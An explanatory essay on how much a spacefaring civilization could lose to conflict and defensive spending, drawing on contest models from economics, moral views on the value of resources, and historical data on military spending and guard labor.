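# Costly conflict and defensive spending among spacefaring powers

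## What conflict could cost a spacefaring civilization

Powers that settle space could end up in costly conflict, using much of what they control to fight, arm and guard themselves instead of for anything worth having. A power here is any independent actor able to hold territory and fight, such as a state, a company, a faction run by AI systems or a whole civilization. Nobody has observed a war of this kind, so arguments about it rest on physics, on theory (mostly from economics and philosophy) and on the history of conflict on Earth. The physics is a much firmer basis than the other two.

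### The stakes

The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is limited because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) estimates that this light could reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those that astronomers can currently observe. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, which Ord does not regard as settled. They are also upper limits, because ships would travel slower than light. Ships that averaged half the speed of light would get half as far, and so reach only an eighth of the volume.

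A civilization can use a star's energy by building a *Dyson swarm*, a mass of collectors that surrounds the star and captures most of its light. Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a single swarm would supply far more energy than humanity has ever had available. Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, urges people who argue about the future of AI to think harder about what building one would take. A *galaxy-spanning civilization*, also called Kardashev type III or K3, uses the energy of a whole galaxy. The term comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilizations by their energy use. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) uses a round figure of 10²² stars for the entire reachable region, or about 500 billion per galaxy.

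### Why several powers might share space

A single owner might end up with all of space. *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from the AI Futures Project dated July 2026, warns that the race to build superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) could leave a handful of people in control of the only such systems on Earth. They might never face a rival. The scenario recommends that the United States and China instead strike a deal, make AI research public, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier, though it does not predict that this will happen. If the plan worked, several powers would be able to settle space at about the same time.

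States and companies already have their own reasons to go into space. On November 3, 2026, President Trump proclaimed all of outer space open to a permanent presence by American citizens, although Smith's *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”* (2026) notes that the proclamation came with neither funding nor direction. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2025) describes a race to establish a permanent human presence on the Moon, and serious concern that the first nation to arrive could keep others out despite the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. *Space governance*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, concludes that serious delay may need more agreement between countries than is feasible, because firms see a growing industry and governments fear an adversary's dominance. This evidence concerns the next few decades and bears only loosely on who will hold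 distant galaxies.

Over longer periods, a civilization with a single founder might split into several. The research organization Forethought argues, in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), that settlements across billions of galaxies would slowly diverge from their parent civilizations through cultural evolution and drift. Neighboring civilizations could also have separate origins. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) modeled civilizations that start far apart, expand as fast as they can and meet at a boundary. He found that almost any plausible sighting of another such civilization would imply some limit on the observer's own expansion.

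### Four kinds of cost

Conflict can make a civilization poorer in four ways. War destroys resources, and weapons and guards use them up even in peacetime. Owners keep their assets in less productive forms to make them harder to attack. Rivals also forgo trade and joint projects.

Destruction is the most visible of these costs, and it rarely affects only the two sides. In 2021 Russia blew up one of its own satellites, which scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments and forced the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their capsules for two hours. In *The tragedy of the orbital commons*, the economist Alexander Salter (2026) admits that five years before the test he dismissed the danger because he thought the damage to a country's reputation would deter it. The most extreme possibility is false vacuum decay, a speculative process in which a bubble expanding at light speed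 would destroy every particle in its path. Forethought lists it among the things a reckless civilization might set off, if physics allows it at all.

Arms cost something even when nobody fires them. In September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary acknowledged that the United States keeps weapons in orbit, which somebody had to build and launch and must now operate. *Guard labor* is the general term for work that protects property and enforces rules instead of producing goods, such as that of soldiers, police and guards. *Defensive overhead* is the share of its resources that a power spends, in peace as well as in war, on keeping others from attacking or robbing it. Over cosmic timescales a small overhead can outweigh a terrible war. A war that consumed a century's entire output would cost a hundred years of output; an overhead of 1%, kept up for a billion years, costs ten million. (The comparison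 changes if the war destroys the stars and machines themselves, because then the output never comes back.)

Protective measures are harder to see because they appear in no military budget. An owner expecting attack might bury machinery under rock, keep idle duplicates, or scatter computers that would work faster side by side. The risk of attack could also affect when an owner uses energy. Some theorists think computation will take less energy as the universe cools, so a patient civilization would store its energy and wait. MacAskill mentions this idea and notes that its details are disputed. If it is right, an owner who doubts the store will survive has reason to use the energy early, even though it would yield less computation. This reasoning is theoretical, and no measurements support it.

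Forethought uses an example to illustrate the trade that rivals forgo. Earl, on Earth, agrees to run hedonium, meaning matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, because Andy wants it to exist. Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl in return, and both would gain. But computers running hedonium probably look the same from a distance as computers running copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the deal for two million years before he finds out. Public goods such as scientific research suffer as well, since nobody can tax distant galaxies to pay for them. Distance alone causes some of these losses, so even well-meaning neighbors would bear part of them. Only the further losses caused by distrust should be counted as losses from conflict.

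The four costs compound. In an invented example, a power holds 1,000 star systems and loses 10 in a war. It devotes 5% of the remaining 990 to weapons and guards, which leaves about 940 for everything else. Protective layouts reduce the yield of those by 3%, to the equivalent of 912. In a peaceful world, it would have kept all 1,000 and gained another 3% from trade, for the equivalent of 1,030. Its total loss is therefore more than 11%, although its military budget is only 5%.

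### Waste, transfer and two kinds of competition

If one power seizes 20 galaxies from another without damaging them, the territory is transferred and the total endowment stays the same. Only the fleets used in the fighting are wasted. Whether the transfer matters depends on what the new owner does with the galaxies. If the conqueror gets half as much value from each galaxy as the previous owner did, the loss is equivalent to destroying 10 galaxies. If it produces nothing of value, the loss is equivalent to destroying all 20. If it gets more value than the previous owner did, the transfer is a gain, leaving aside the wrong of the conquest.

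MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, who wrote part of *Better Futures* together, suspect that the best uses of resources achieve far more per unit than almost any other use. If so, taking a galaxy from someone who had found one of those rare uses would lose nearly all the galaxy's value. But most owners will not have found one, and taking their galaxies would mostly replace one mediocre use with another.

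Two problems with competition itself correspond roughly to waste and transfer. *Negative-sum competition* leaves every party worse off than they would be under some alternative available to them all. Suppose two equal powers each spend 10% of their resources on arms, and the balance between them would be the same if each spent 1%. Cutting back would free 9% of each power's resources, so each would give up anything up to that amount for a reliable agreement. A race to claim galaxies can have the same structure if the racers burn up stars to go faster, though Forethought thinks it is unclear how much they could burn. No party wants the waste for its own sake, so they have at least something to negotiate.

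Competition can also favor bad values, even when it wastes nothing. A power that is willing to lie, exploit its workers or skip moral reflection may outgrow a more scrupulous one and eventually hold most of the territory. A treaty helps less here, because the winner doesn't want to change the outcome. The extreme case is the power-maximizer, an agent that values growth and control for their own sake. Such an agent may even enjoy building weapons, and would then reject the disarmament deal that the two equal powers above would sign. Its neighbors would have to keep arming against it, so its values would also cause permanent waste that a treaty could not end.

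### From lost resources to lost value

How much value a civilization loses when it loses resources, if any, depends on one's moral view, and reasonable views differ widely.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future on a scale where extinction scores 0 and a best feasible future, one in which things go exceptionally well, scores 1. They set the scores in between by comparing futures to gambles. For example, a future scores 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

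On the simplest view, value is proportional to resources, so twice as many galaxies, put to equally good use, are twice as good. Total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, is the standard example. On this view, an overhead of 10% loses 10% of the value, or 2 billion galaxies' worth out of 20 billion. Ord calculated that each year of delay in setting out shrinks the reachable volume by about one part in 5 billion, so the overhead would lose about as much value as waiting half a billion years to leave.

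Such views have a consequence that many people cannot accept. They rate a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above the certainty of a happy, free and peaceful civilization confined to the solar system. That is one motive for supposing that value levels off as resources grow. A simple formula with this shape is

V = R / (R + k)

where R is the quantity of resources and k is the quantity that gets a civilization halfway to the ceiling. Let k be a million galaxies. With all 20 billion galaxies V is 0.99995, and with 10% of them lost to overhead it is 0.99994. The difference is about six parts in a million. Even if conflict consumed 99% of the endowment, V would still be 0.995. Someone who holds this view can regard military waste among the galaxies with something close to indifference.

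But this indifference depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe already contains vast numbers of other civilizations, then everything humanity could add is a tiny step along a smooth curve, which is almost straight over that distance. Losing 10% of the endowment would again mean losing about 10% of what humanity could contribute. The loss becomes negligible only if there is a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find such views hard to defend. One of their objections is that such a view can prefer one option even when another gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

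They also suggest treating value as the product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1, so one very low score makes the total low. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which gives an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021.

Suppose four factors in this model stand at 0.8, and a 10% overhead from conflict lowers a fifth, the share of resources left for good uses, to 0.9. The value of the future is then 0.8⁴ × 0.9, or 0.37, compared with 0.41 without the overhead. This is still a 10% loss, so multiplying the factors does not make the overhead itself any worse. The proportional loss grows when conflict damages several factors at once. If life under permanent threat also reduces freedom and diversity by 10% each, the three reductions together leave 0.9³, or 0.73, of the value, a loss of 27%. Other flaws also reduce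 the gain from removing the overhead. Removing it adds 0.04 to this future, but would add 0.1 to a future with no other flaws and almost nothing to one that some other mistake had already ruined.

It is unclear how far to trust the product of these factors. When MacAskill and Moorhouse draw five factors independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average future scores about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034. The uniform distributions are a convenience, though, and independence is a strong assumption. A civilization that can settle its conflicts with little loss probably also does better on some of the other factors. If the factors rise and fall together, the average future is better than the toy model implies, and persistent conflict suggests that a civilization is also doing badly on the rest.

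### Suffering

War uses up resources that could have done good, and it also creates things that are bad in themselves, such as terror, injury and cruelty to prisoners. If digital minds can suffer, a victor could inflict all of these on enormous numbers of copies. MacAskill tentatively gives bads such as suffering between four and ten times the weight of comparable goods. Suppose 1% of the endowment went to producing suffering instead of good. Counting only lost resources would put the loss at 1% at most. On a proportional view with MacAskill's weights, total value would fall by 5% to 11%, with one point for the good forgone and four to ten for the harm.

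Military waste matters little on some of the views on which suffering matters most. On one such view, value levels off towards a maximum, goods and bads are totalled separately and weighted equally, and a happy civilization around a single star already achieves half the maximum. If a civilization filled all 10²² stars and devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bads, those bads would use a single star system's worth of resources, enough to subtract half the maximum. Since the goods can't add more than the maximum, the future would score at most 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling would avoid this result, but MacAskill and Moorhouse object that a tiny shift in the balance between two enormous totals could then move a future from as bad as extinction to nearly ideal.

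If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, powers may get by with small arsenals and few wars. But Forethought warns that a civilization could then create suffering on an astronomical scale without anyone outside being able to stop it.

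## How much of a prize rivals spend on fighting over it

Economists can derive defensive overhead, instead of guessing it, from how much each side gains by arming. They use *contest models*, in which each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, depends on how much both sides spend on fighting. The results are theoretical, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) knew of no attempt to estimate the central formula from real conflicts when they surveyed the field in *Economics of Conflict*.

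### A fixed prize

The formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study how people compete for government favors. If N powers spend G₁, G₂ and so on, the first power wins with probability

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ + …)

where the sum runs over all N powers. The exponent m is *decisiveness*, which measures how strongly a lead in arms turns into a larger share of the prize. A power that outspends its only rival two to one wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, and 89% if m is 3. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe. The same formula can describe a peaceful division in which each side's share matches its arms. A power that cares only about its average winnings is indifferent between the two.

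Suppose the prize has a fixed value V, as an empty galaxy might. Each power spends more on arms until one more unit of spending adds only one unit to its expected winnings. When all N powers spend the same amount G, an extra unit raises a power's chance of winning by m(N−1)/(N²G), where m measures how strongly spending affects that chance. Multiplying this by V and setting the result equal to 1 gives G = m(N−1)V/N². Together the powers spend the fraction m(N−1)/N of the prize.

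This fraction, the share of the prize that rivals use up competing for it, is called *dissipation*. With m = 1, two powers dissipate half the prize and ten dissipate 90%. As the number of powers grows, dissipation approaches but never reaches the 100% that Tullock assumed in 1967. The formula stops working when m is above N/(N−1), because each power would then spend more than it could expect to win and would do better to stay out.

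### Fighting over what the rivals produce

Powers that have already settled space also fight over each other's output, and arming shrinks that output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a model of this case. Let each of N equal powers have resources R. Each puts G into arms and produces R − G with the rest. All the output goes into one pool, which the powers then split according to arms. The equilibrium, where no power gains by changing its own spending alone, follows in four steps:

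1. An extra unit of arms raises the buyer's share by m(N−1)/(N²G). The pool is N(R−G), so the gain is m(N−1)(R−G)/(NG).
2. The same unit removes one unit of output from the pool. The buyer would have received 1/N of it, so that is the cost.
3. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives m(N−1)(R−G) = G.
4. Solving for the share of resources that goes to arms gives

G/R = m(N−1) / (1 + m(N−1))

If n rivals fight over everything they produce, each spends a share m(n − 1)/(m(n − 1) + 1) of its resources on arms, where m measures how strongly relative arms spending affects who wins. Hausken (2005) gives this formula in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*. For two powers it reduces to m/(m + 1), which matches the result in Garfinkel and Skaperdas. With m = 1, two powers each spend half their resources on arms, and ten each spend 90%.

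If two powers each have 100 units and spend 50, the pool is 100 and each receives 50. If one power raised its spending to 60, it would get 55% of a pool of 90, or about 49. If it instead cut its spending to 40, it would get 44% of a pool of 110, also about 49, so either change would leave it slightly worse off.

The shares are so high because a power's rivals bear most of the loss in output when it arms. With ten powers, each bears only a tenth of the loss from its own arming. For the same reason, *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict* (1997) found that spending tends to be relatively higher in conflict models than in the basic fixed-prize model. If m is 0.5, ten powers use up 45% of the prize in the fixed-prize model and 82% of what they could have produced in the conflict model.

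### When rivals can seize only part of it

It is extreme to assume that rivals can seize everything. Suppose they can take only a fraction f of each power's output, and the owner keeps the rest whatever happens. An extra unit of arms now gains f times as much as before. It also costs more, because the buyer loses all of the safe part of the output it gives up, 1 − f, plus its usual 1/N of the exposed part. Setting gain equal to cost again gives

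G/R = mf(N−1) / (N − (N−1)f + mf(N−1))

For two powers this becomes mf/(2 − f + mf), and setting f = 1 recovers the earlier formula. With f = 0.1 and m = 1, each power spends 5% of its resources on arms. If each starts with 100 units, it spends 5 and ends up with 95. A power that alone raised its spending to 7 or cut it to 3 would end up with less than 95. If the two powers shared the 20 billion galaxies of the cosmic endowment, cutting arms spending from 50% to 5% would free 9 billion galaxies' worth of resources.

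| Number of powers | All exposed, m = 0.5 | All exposed, m = 1 | 10% exposed, m = 0.5 | 10% exposed, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 4.7% | 9% |
| 100 | 98% | 99% | 5.2% | 9.9% |

Adding rivals does great damage when everything is exposed, but has a limited effect when little is. In fact, average spending in equilibrium can never exceed f, however many rivals there are and however decisive arms are. Any power could disarm completely and still keep the fraction 1 − f of its resources, so none will accept an arrangement that leaves it with less. (At high decisiveness the formula can give a figure above f. No stable level of spending exists there, but the cap on the average still holds.)

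This makes it important to measure f correctly, as the share that rivals could take from an owner with no defenses. That may be far more than they ever take from a well-armed one. A power that has never lost a star system might still lose all of them if it disarmed, in which case f is 1. Burying or scattering assets may lower f, but those measures have costs too.

These formulas assume that each power wants output for itself and doesn't care what happens to its rival. If each instead counts a unit lost by the other as half a unit gained, the two-power formula still applies, with 1.5f in place of f. For f = 0.1 and m = 1, this hostility raises spending from 5% to 7.5%. If each valued the other's output at half its own, the powers would still spend 2.5%. Exposing all output would raise spending to 50%, even between powers that bore each other no ill will.

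### An arms race as movement toward equilibrium

The model also shows how powers could reach such high spending from a peaceful start. Take two powers with m = 1 and everything exposed, each spending 2% on arms out of habit. A power's best reply to a rival that spends the fraction h is √(2h) − h, which is 18% when h = 0.02. If one power spent that much while its rival stayed at 2%, it would win 90% of the pool and raise its income from 98 to 162. The rival's best reply to 18% is 42%, and the best reply to 42% is almost 50%. The race stops at 50%, where each power's income has fallen to 50.

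Each step was a sensible reply to the one before, and neither side had to misjudge the other or want a war. Spending stops rising at a level that depends on f and m. With only 10% of output exposed, the best reply to a rival that spends 2% is to spend 4.3%, and spending then settles at 5%.

The powers may never fight. Skaperdas points out that war destroys output and has an uncertain result, so both sides usually prefer to divide the output peacefully, under the threat of war. They still pay for the arms that determine their shares. Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, modeled two equal sides and found that guarding a settlement always took more arms than fighting did. A long peace is therefore weak evidence that the powers spend little on arms.

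### Unequal powers

Real rivals would differ in size and skill. If two powers have different resources but are equally productive, the basic model predicts that they spend the same amount on arms. If one has 140 units and the other 60, with m = 1 and everything exposed, each spends 50 and they split the remaining 100 equally. That spending is 36% of the richer power's resources and 83% of the poorer one's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side spends a larger share because it has less to lose by giving up production and more to gain by taking from its neighbor.

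Once the poorer power holds less than a quarter of all resources, it spends everything it has on arms and still can't match the richer power's spending. As its share shrinks further, total arms spending falls, but slowly, because the fraction of all resources spent on arms equals the square root of the poorer power's share. A rival with 1% of all resources still causes 10% of the total to go to arms, and one with 0.01% causes 1% to. These figures assume that the decisiveness, m, is 1. If it were higher, such a small force would win much less, and the larger power would need to spend less to counter it.

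When two powers differ in productivity, the less productive one arms more because it has less to gain from producing. With m = 1, a power that produces a quarter as much as its rival from each unit of resources buys twice as many arms and takes two-thirds of the output. Skaperdas compares this with the peoples of Central Asia who repeatedly conquered richer settled states. He also describes work showing that a country may refuse a better technology, even a free one, because adopting it would weaken its position. But he warns against taking the result literally. When the two sides produce different goods that are worth more together, greater resources usually do bring greater power.

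### Dual-use arms, alliances and repetition

Some military spending has peaceful uses. A laser that pushes cargo between planets, for example, could also burn a ship. If a fifth of all arms spending comes back as useful output, the net loss stays the same because both sides buy more arms. Two fully exposed powers with m = 1 raise their arms from 50% of resources to 62.5%, recover a fifth of that, and still lose 50%. Only the ratio of arms matters in Tullock's formula, so both sides respond to the lower net cost of arms by buying more. The net loss starts to shrink only when half of arms spending comes back, because by then both powers have no more resources to put into arms.

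Alliances could save more. Ten powers that merge into two disciplined blocs would spend 50% of the prize's value on arms instead of 90%. But the members of a winning bloc may fight over the winnings, as Garfinkel (2003) emphasizes in *On The Stability Of Group Formation*. In her model, where groups compete for control of a resource, forming groups still reduces the severity of conflict over it. In Hausken's model, where groups fight over their own output, alliances save nothing if members fight each other as decisively as the blocs do. An alliance therefore helps only to the extent that its members spend less on settling their disputes than unallied powers would.

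A model with a single round of arming also leaves out reputation and revenge. Suppose the two fully exposed powers agree to disarm, and each will arm forever if the other cheats. Peace gives each of them 100 per round. A cheater gets 200 once and 50 in every later round. A power gains nothing by cheating if it values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one. Powers that plan over millions of years would seem to meet that condition easily.

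But the test assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. If one round of cheating can cripple a rival for good, patience makes attack more attractive, because the winner enjoys the gains for longer. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this is an important reason why rational, well-informed sides might fight. *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (McAfee, 2000) models two sides that repeatedly try to push back a border. In one kind of equilibrium they fight to the end, and in another hostilities stop. Much may depend on how far an early winner can build on its success. *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) found, in theory and experiments, that cooperation broke down rapidly when those in power had an advantage in the next contest.

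### When one side takes over

Rivalry may also end with a single winner. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defines anarchy as any situation in which rivals take and hold resources with no higher authority controlling them. His examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and fights between male elephant seals. He argues that anarchy can be stable, but only if decisiveness is low enough and every participant earns enough to survive. Otherwise it gives way to a hierarchy or to what he calls amorphy, in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, like fish in the open sea.

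Decisiveness matters because powers can use the territory they win to build more arms. Suppose two powers spend the same fraction of their resources on arms and then divide all territory by Tullock's formula. The new ratio of their holdings is the old ratio raised to the power m, so a lead shrinks if m is below 1 and grows if m is above 1. With m = 0.5, a lead of 4 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1 and then to 1.4 to 1. With m = 2, a lead of 1.1 to 1 grows to 21 to 1 in five rounds.

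The survival condition limits the number of powers. If ten equal powers have all their resources exposed and m = 1, each lives on a tenth of its resources. If a power needs 15% of its resources to survive, at most six can last.

Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, objects that Hirshleifer treats each side as a single actor. Real groups have members who leave the fighting to others. When Hausken includes them, anarchy remains stable even when m is above 1, although it is easier to upset. A power run by many copies of one AI system might have few such shirkers, which would bring it closer to Hirshleifer's case. Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, objects instead that anarchy need not be violent. Medieval merchants obeyed their own courts because those who refused lost their trading partners. Losing trading partners would matter much less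 to a power that can live entirely off its own stars.

History offers some support for the idea that one power takes over. Levine and Modica calculate that a single dominant state ruled China for roughly 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, with five interruptions. One region can't show how common such dominance is, and the model doesn't address whether the winner would use its territory well. Hierarchy also saves little if several rulers remain. Konrad and Skaperdas find that competing lords typically use up everything their subjects save through collective protection.

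### Whether growing wealth lowers the share

In the basic model, the share doesn't depend on wealth. R doesn't appear in the formula, so powers that become a thousand times richer buy a thousand times as many arms. The share falls only if wealth grows in forms that rivals can't take. Two powers that each own 100 safe units and compete for a prize worth 10, with m = 1, spend 2.5% of their wealth on the contest. When each owns 1,000 units and the prize is still worth 10, they spend 0.25%. Settling space is less likely to reduce the share this way, because much of the new wealth is territory, which rivals may be able to seize.

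Other assumptions make growth harmful. In a variant that Hirshleifer also studied, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' arms rather than the ratio. A tiny arsenal then gives little advantage over none, so complete disarmament can be stable. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that such a contest can lead to peace, submission, insurgency or war. But if two equal powers fight over their own output, disarmament lasts only while they are poor. Beyond a certain level of wealth, each keeps its production constant and puts all further growth into arms. This variant is hard to believe at large scales, because it implies that 100 extra ships help as much in a battle between millions as in one between dozens.

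Even with Tullock's formula, growth can raise the share of resources spent on arms if the value of resources levels off. Suppose each power values output by the earlier formula V = R/(R + k), with k as the halfway point, and the winner of a war takes everything. A rich power then has a strong reason to arm, because it loses almost no value by producing less but would lose everything in a defeat. With m = 1, two powers that own much less than k each spend about 50% of their resources on arms, while two that own 50 times k each spend 91%. If the rich powers instead divide their output peacefully in proportion to arms, they also spend 50%.

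## What military spending and guard labor show

In contest models, the share of resources that goes to arms ranges from a few percent to nearly everything, depending mainly on how much rivals could seize. Real states in peacetime are near the bottom of that range. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates that governments spent $2,887 billion on their militaries in 2025, or $352 per person. This was the highest total it has recorded, but only 2.5% of world output.

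### Military spending in peacetime

World military spending rose by 41% in real terms between 2016 and 2025, but only from 2.2% to 2.5% of output. China's spending rose by 62% and stayed at 1.7% of its output. These figures roughly match the basic contest model, in which wealth doesn't affect the share of output spent on the military. But the figures would be the same if governments simply budgeted a fixed percentage of output every year.

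Even states with hostile neighbors rarely spend a tenth of their economic output on their militaries. In 2025 Algeria spent 8.8%, Israel 7.8%, Azerbaijan 6.5% and Armenia 6.1%. The United States, which accounts for a third of all military spending, spent 3.1%. Russia spent 7.5% while fighting the largest war in Europe since 1945. Ukraine, at 40%, was the only country above 9%.

The war in Ukraine allows a rough test of the paradox of power, the prediction that a poorer rival spends a larger share of its resources on arms. SIPRI's figures imply that Ukraine produces about 8% of the two countries' combined output. With decisiveness (m) set to 1 and all output open to seizure, the model predicts that Ukraine spends its entire output on arms and that the two countries together spend 28% of their combined output. They actually spent about 10%. Ukraine does spend the larger share, as predicted,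 but the model's spending levels are far too high, probably in part because Ukraine has no prospect of seizing most of Russia's output. Ukraine's partners also gave its state budget $52.2 billion in 2025, so it didn't have to pay for the war from its own output alone.

These figures understate defensive overhead. SIPRI counts soldiers' pay and pensions, weapons, military research, paramilitary forces and military activity in space. It leaves out civil defense, ordinary policing, private guards, locks and the continuing cost of past wars, such as veterans' benefits. NATO's new target suggests how much the definition matters. Its members agreed in 2025 to spend 5% of output by 2035, of which up to 1.5 points can go to related items such as protecting infrastructure and preparing civilians for emergencies. That category could also make defensive spending look higher than it is, since governments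 may try to stretch it, as Italy reportedly did with a bridge to Sicily.

### The Cold War and the world wars

A chart in Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of Global Defense Spending* (2026) shows world military spending falling in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Cold War had kept military spending well above today's share of world output, at roughly 6% in the early 1960s. US military spending peaked at about 14% of national output in 1953, during the Korean War, and was still around 6% in the mid-1980s. Most Western estimates put Soviet military spending in the 1980s at between 10% and 20% of output, but they are hard to check because Soviet prices bore little relation to costs.

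Total war took a far larger share of output. In the First World War, government spending, most of it military, passed a third of output in Britain and reached about half or more in France and Germany. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that military spending in the Second World War peaked at roughly 40% of national income in the United States, 55% in Britain, 60% in the Soviet Union, 70% in Germany and 75% in Japan. Imports and plunder made some of these figures possible. The Soviet Union received American supplies, and Germany took food, goods and labor from the countries it occupied.

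Governments that believed they might lose everything spent on the scale that the models predict for fully exposed powers. But they kept it up for only a few years, partly by letting houses and civilian machinery wear out. Nobody knows whether a human society could spend 60% of its output on war for a century.

### Earlier states

Claims that earlier states spent most of their money on war are usually about government budgets, which were tiny by modern standards. Historians estimate that the army took well over half of the early Roman Empire's budget, but that the budget was only about 5% of output. The army's share of output was therefore perhaps 3% or 4%, not far from what many states spend now. In its eighteenth-century wars, Britain spent more than half of its government budget on fighting, or roughly a tenth of national income. The Roman figures are especially uncertain because historians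 have to estimate both the budget and the output.

The military's share of government spending still differs widely from its share of economic output. In 2025, Russia's military took 20% of government spending and 7.5% of output, while Ukraine's took 63% and 40%. Algeria's military took 25% of government spending, a larger share than Russia's. For a question about the cosmic endowment, the share of output is the relevant figure because it measures what the whole society gave up.

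Older figures also miss a lot of private defense. A village that built its own wall, or a lord who kept armed servants, paid for protection that does not appear in treasury records. A low military share for an early state may mean only that its subjects had to defend themselves.

### Guard labor

Counting workers instead of budgets captures some of this private protection. The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev did this for the United States in *Guard Labor* (2004), and their figure was much larger than any peacetime military budget. Their model assumes that employers can't write a contract that fixes how hard people work. An employer can get more effort by paying well, so that workers fear losing the job, or by hiring supervisors to catch those who slack. The government taxes profits to pay for police, prisons and the army. Guard labor is everyone in the model except ordinary employed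 workers, owners and people raising children.

In the data, this means:

- supervisors
- police, court and prison staff, and private guards
- soldiers, civilian defense employees and workers who make military equipment
- prisoners
- the unemployed

Bowles and Jayadev include the last two groups, although they guard nothing, because the threat of prison or joblessness helps make other people comply. By this count, guard labor rose from 6% of the US labor force in 1890 to 26% in 2002. The last column below shows the total without supervisors and the unemployed.

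| Year | All guard labor | Supervisors | Unemployed | Military, guards and prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| 1929 | 6.9% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| 1948 | 18.9% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| 1966 | 20.9% | 9.9% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| 1979 | 23.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| 1989 | 24.9% | 13.2% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 2002 | 26.1% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 5.6% |

Supervisors account for about three-quarters of the rise in guard labor. Without them and the unemployed, guard labor fell from 6.5% of the labor force in 1966 to 5.6% in 2002, compared with 26% in 2002 when both groups are included. Within the narrower count, the military shrank from 5.4% of the labor force to 1.5%, while police, private guards and prisoners grew to about 4%.

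The biggest jump in supervisors, from 1.4% to 9.8% between 1929 and 1948, coincides with a change of source. Estimates for the years before the Second World War use the census category of managers and administrators, while those from 1948 to 1989 use detailed job descriptions. Bowles and Jayadev found that the two sources agreed closely in the years they compared, so the jump may well be real. In surveys from 1980, about 20% of the labor force said they directed other people's tasks, but only 10.6% said they both directed tasks and could reward or punish the people doing them.

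Later counts of guard labor also depend on the definition. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, count occupations devoted to getting work out of others, and find that these rose from 19.5% of the labor force in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. Center for American Progress' *Low Standards Hurt Security Officers' Ability To Make Ends Meet* counts security officers alone, at 1.2 million in the United States in 2023, which is less than 1% of the labor force.

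### Whether supervisors belong in the count

Econlib (2007) objects that supervisors may add value, not just enforce discipline. If they added nothing, a firm could make more money by cutting back on supervision, and workers could avoid it by working for themselves. The economic historian Douglass North estimated that half of US output goes to what he called transaction processing, but thought much of this work made production more efficient by making property rights function.

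The objection is right that many real supervisors also train people and solve technical problems, as Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge. But the argument about profits doesn't refute their model, in which a firm that cut supervision would lose money because its workers would slack off. The waste arises because firms use too much supervision and too little pay. A higher wage transfers money from the employer to the worker, so society loses nothing, whereas an hour of supervision uses up an hour of labor, and each employer ignores that difference. Rivals in a contest model overspend on arms for a similar reason.

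An estimate of defensive overhead should clearly include soldiers, police and private guards, but not most supervisors. Imprisonment is a loss caused by enforcement, though it is not itself a defensive expense. The unemployed should be left out because most of them would be out of work for other reasons. Counted this way, the American figure is around 5% of the labor force. Adding it to the military's share of output would count the army twice.

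### Inequality and trust

Among 17 rich countries, guard labor ranged from about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to more than a fifth in Britain and the United States. These figures leave out police and private guards, for which Bowles and Jayadev had no comparable data. Countries with more unequal incomes had more guard labor, with a correlation of 0.91, but the chart of this relationship shows only eight countries, and almost all of the effect comes from supervisors. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that inequality raises spending on soldiers or police, and even poorer evidence that unequal powers in space would arm more.

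The direction of causation is also unclear. Petach and Wilson find the same association across local areas in the United States, and less guard labor where more workers belong to unions. In *Inequality and Guard Labor, or Prohibition and Guard Labor?*, Geloso and Kufenko (2017) propose that the war on drugs weakened institutions and trust, which pushed private employers and owners to pay for more supervision. Both explanations could be true.

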